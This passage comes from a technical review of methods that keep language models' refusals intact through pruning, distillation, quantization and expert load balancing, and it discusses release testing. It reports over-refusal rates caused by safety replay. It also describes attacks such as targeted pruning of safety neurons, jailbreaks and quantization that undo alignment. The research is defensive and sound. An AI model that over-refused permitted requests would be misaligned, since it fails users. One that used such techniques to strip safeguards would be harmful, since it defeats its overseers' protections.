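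It is unclear how often harmless training produces conflicts for projection to remove. Yi and colleagues found an average cosine similarity close to zero on harmless data. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports conflicts in a large fraction of the steps when fine-tuning a Llama model on a harmless sentiment task. Both can be true, since an average near zero can include many negative values. *NeuronGuard* also uses a more demanding safety loss, which requires the model to refuse with some of its neurons switched off.

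The effect on safety depends on which gradient the method corrects. Gao and colleagues choose one at random whenever the two conflict. In the example above, correcting the safety gradient gives $(0.8, 0.4)$. Adding the unchanged efficiency gradient gives $(-0.2, 2.4)$, and a step in the opposite direction makes safety slightly worse. A developer who wants to protect refusal should always correct the efficiency gradient.

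In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use projection to remove from the safety gradient everything that overlaps with the gradients of a few small general-ability datasets, deliberately including any helpful overlap. After supervised and preference training on safety, the average gain across their tests for Qwen2.5-7B was 42.7% with projection and 34.0% without it. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 33.0% with projection and 19.7% without. This method could suit a developer who has already compressed a model and wants to repair its refusals without losing other abilities.

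Projection can't help when a batch contains no safety examples, because there is no safety gradient to compare with. If one training sequence in 10,000 is harmful and a batch holds 1,000 sequences, about 90% of batches contain none, so the developer has to supply a separate safety batch at each step. Even then, if the safety loss compares the model with its original version, its gradient is zero at first because the two are identical. Projection therefore has no effect until the model has drifted. Projection also can't correct changes made without gradients, such as one-shot pruning or the bias updates that balance experts.

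Entesari and Fazlyab combine projection with their limit. Let $h$ be the amount by which the model exceeds the limit, which is negative if the model is within it, and let $g_h$ be the gradient of $h$. Each step adds $w\,g_h$ to the task gradient, where

$$w = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\kappa h - g_h \cdot g_{\text{task}}}{\lVert g_h \rVert^2}\right)$$

and $\kappa$ sets how quickly training corrects a violation. Exactly at the limit, this is ordinary projection. Beyond the limit, the step also moves the model back towards it. Well within the limit, the method tolerates some conflict.

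The method was tested on Qwen-3.5-4B with a set of harmful examples half the size of the fine-tuning set. The table gives unsafe-response rates and accuracy for two tasks.

| Training | Sentiment: unsafe | Sentiment: accuracy | Maths: unsafe | Maths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before task training | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 44.5% | 96.7% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
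| Limit with projection | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The limit kept the unsafe-response rate close to its starting level, but the model learned far less mathematics. Like other methods that compare a model with an earlier version of itself, this one also leaves an initially unsafe model unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses to 78.6% of prompts before the task training and to 78–79% afterwards.

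### Replay and staying close to the original model

Replay mixes safety examples into later training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared it with a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs on the same examples. In Mistral-7B, replay prevented most unsafe responses but greatly increased over-refusal, while the penalty changed both only slightly. Combining the two methods caused less over-refusal than replay alone, but on Mistral it also prevented fewer unsafe responses. Task scores stayed similar throughout, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the over-refusal.

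*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that replaying more safety examples brings diminishing safety gains and noticeably more over-refusal, and that small, carefully chosen sets do better.

The choice of harmless examples also affects how often a model over-refuses. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) takes the innocent parts of harmful prompts and builds harmless requests from them. In one test on Llama 2, 248 such requests produced much less over-refusal than about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca. General instructions probably contain too few harmless requests that look dangerous for the model to learn when not to refuse.

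A penalty for departing from the original model needs very little data. With ten harmful prompts, SafeGrad's unsafe-response rate was 4.6% when it matched the original model's probabilities and 31.5% when it trained on written refusals. Training on written refusals needed at least 100 examples to come close, probably because refusals carry less information than the full probabilities.

The penalty requires a safe model to copy. A developer who prunes or distils an aligned model can use the original, and one who trains early exits can use the full-depth model. No safe model exists yet when load balancing shapes the experts during pretraining, so the penalty can help only if balancing continues after safety training.

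### Weighting the worst-served group

Another approach minimises the highest loss among groups of prompts, $\max_g L_g$, instead of the average loss. In the earlier distillation example, the average loss was only 0.2003 nats, but the loss on harmful prompts was 3 nats. Training would therefore concentrate on refusals until the loss on harmful prompts fell to the level of the other groups, however rare harmful prompts were.

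To do this, a developer would have to label harmful prompts as a group. Harmless prompts that resemble them should form another group, because nothing else in the loss would stop the model from refusing them too.

*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* applies the idea to experts. In each layer, it attributes part of the prediction loss to each expert that ran, and gives more weight to experts with a high loss. If $\ell_i$ is a running average of the loss attributed to expert $i$, its weight $w_i$ changes by

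$$w \leftarrow \operatorname{softmax}(w + \eta\,\ell)$$

This method did not slow training. With it, a model with 10.3 billion parameters averaged 67.67% on seven general benchmarks, compared with 66.25% with standard training. When the researchers forced a smaller model to use experts that its router had ranked in the middle, its loss rose to 7.07, while the standard version's loss rose to 7.25.

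None of these tests measured safety, and the researchers note that they built no tests of rare subjects. The weighting may also have been mild. At the rate of 0.01 used for the best large model, an expert whose attributed loss is one unit higher gets only about 1% more weight, so the gain may have come from another part of the method, such as the way it attributes losses. An expert also processes plenty of ordinary text, so weak refusals might barely raise its loss.

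### Spreading refusal over more of the network

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko make refusal depend less on any small part of the network. They compare activations on pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts, and mark the 1% of neurons in certain layers that differ most. They switch these off and repeat the search, five times in all. Training then runs in three stages:

1. The method freezes all the marked neurons and switches off the most important ones.
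2. It trains the rest of the model to prefer safe answers, and switches off more of the marked neurons at regular intervals until none are active.
3. It turns all the marked neurons back on.

The table shows the results for four models. The pruning attack finds and removes the neurons that matter most for safety in the finished model. Its harm score runs from 0 to 1. The jailbreak column shows the average unsafe-response rate over ten types of jailbreak.

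| Model | Harm score after pruning attack | Jailbreaks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 41.6% → 13.2% | 2% → 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 48.3% → 17.8% | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 53.1% → 33.0% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 68.8% → 27.2% | 3% → 1% |

Switching off the right neurons was essential. In Gemma, the same preference training gave a harm score of 0.52 with no neurons switched off and 0.50 with random ones switched off. Switching off all the marked neurons at the start gave 0.38, so the gradual schedule helped too.

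The over-refusal results are less certain. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko measured over-refusal on 100 XSTest prompts after training on the other 150 harmless prompts in that set, so the rate could be higher on unfamiliar prompts.

NeuronGuard uses a similar idea but searches for the important neurons again every 200 steps. It cut the success rate of another pruning attack on Llama-3.1-8B from 89% to 4%, compared with 29% when Gao and colleagues fixed the list of neurons in advance. Their method trains the model to give a stock refusal to harmful prompts, and they report task accuracy but not over-refusal.

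Both teams tested attacks that deliberately target safety. Pruning for speed doesn't target safety, but it usually removes many more neurons. A model with refusal spread across its neurons should also keep refusing more reliably after this kind of pruning, but the experiments don't show whether it would still refuse after losing whole layers.

### Data, cost and over-refusal

The table gives the requirements of each method in the experiments above.

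| Method | Safety data | Extra cost | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay in a weighted sum | 500 examples per 5,000 task examples | About 10% more training examples | Up 53 points in Mistral |
| Penalty for departing from the original | The same 500 examples | The original's outputs, computed once | Up 5 points in Mistral |
| Limit with projection | 5,000 safe replies | About twice the time per step | Not reported |
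| SafeGrad | 10 to 200 harmful prompts | 3.8 times the memory-hours, or twice with written refusals | Not reported |
| Worst-group weighting of experts | None, but also no safety target | No measured slowdown | Not reported |
| Gradual removal of safety neurons | 1,000 preference pairs and 1,000 harmless examples | A second, frozen copy of the model in memory | Between 4 points lower and 2 higher |

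The compute requirements for projection apply to fine-tuning runs of about a thousand steps. Doubling the compute for a pretraining run would defeat the purpose of an efficiency loss, so these methods suit the short stages after pretraining.

### Aligning before or after compression

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that developers should align a model before they distil it. Preference training usually rewards good answers while penalising departures from a reference model, which is normally the model that training started from. If $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best achievable probabilities are

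$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a refusal earns a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training can then multiply the odds of a refusal by about 22,000. If the starting model refuses with a probability of 1%, the trained model can refuse 99.6% of the time. If distillation had reduced that probability to one in a million, the trained model would refuse only 2% of the time. Refusals would also be so rare during training that there would be little to reward.

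Their experiments with language models provide limited support. They compared aligning a SmolLM2 model with 360 million parameters before distilling it to 135 million with distilling it first and then aligning the smaller model. Aligning first gave higher rewards. But the target was text that resembled the larger model's most typical output, not a rare behaviour. The larger model's size could also explain why it was easier to align.

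A simple remedy for a small model that never refuses is supervised fine-tuning on refusals before preference training. This fine-tuning has the strongest effect when the model gives refusals a low probability.

Some evidence also supports putting safety training last. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite work by Ung and colleagues, who found that task training damaged safety more when it came after safety training than before it. In their own experiments with three tasks, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that much of the variation in final safety was associated with which task came last.

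*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that 6–21% of previously unbiased answers became biased when model weights were stored in 3 bits. It suggests simulating this loss of precision during alignment, or fine-tuning briefly on a few ambiguous prompts after compression, but presents both only as proposals.

The two orders can be combined. A developer can align the full model, include harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them in the data for distillation or repair, and finish with a short round of safety training. Aligning the full model first provides a safe teacher, and the final round can correct damage from compression. Load balancing has to start in pretraining, so the developer has less choice about the order, but can turn it off before safety training begins.

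### What to compare before release

A release test should compare the efficient model with the full model it replaces. The efficient model should run with the same numerical precision, number of experts and exit rule that users will get. The test should give both models the same harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and ordinary tasks. The harmful requests should include jailbreaks, since models that skip layers or experts can refuse plain harmful requests but answer disguised ones.

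Comparing the models prompt by prompt shows which refusals have disappeared, even if new refusals keep the total steady. Results should also be separated by category of harm, because a model could become more cautious about insults and less cautious about weapons without the total changing.

Many studies in this field use only 100 to 300 harmful prompts, which is too few to detect small changes. A developer needs about 1,100 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the unsafe-response rate from 2% to 4%, at the 5% significance level, if the two sets of results are independent. Using the same prompts for both models usually reduces this number.

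Internal measurements can't replace these tests. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, replay moved Mistral's refusal direction further from the original than the penalty did, yet it led to fewer unsafe responses. A developer who checked only how far that direction had moved could have rejected the safer model. After replay, Llama-3-8B kept most of its refusals even when the researchers removed its refusal direction.

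If users will be able to fine-tune the model, the developer should repeat the comparison after briefly fine-tuning the models on harmless data, because two models that give unsafe responses equally often at release can differ greatly after this training.
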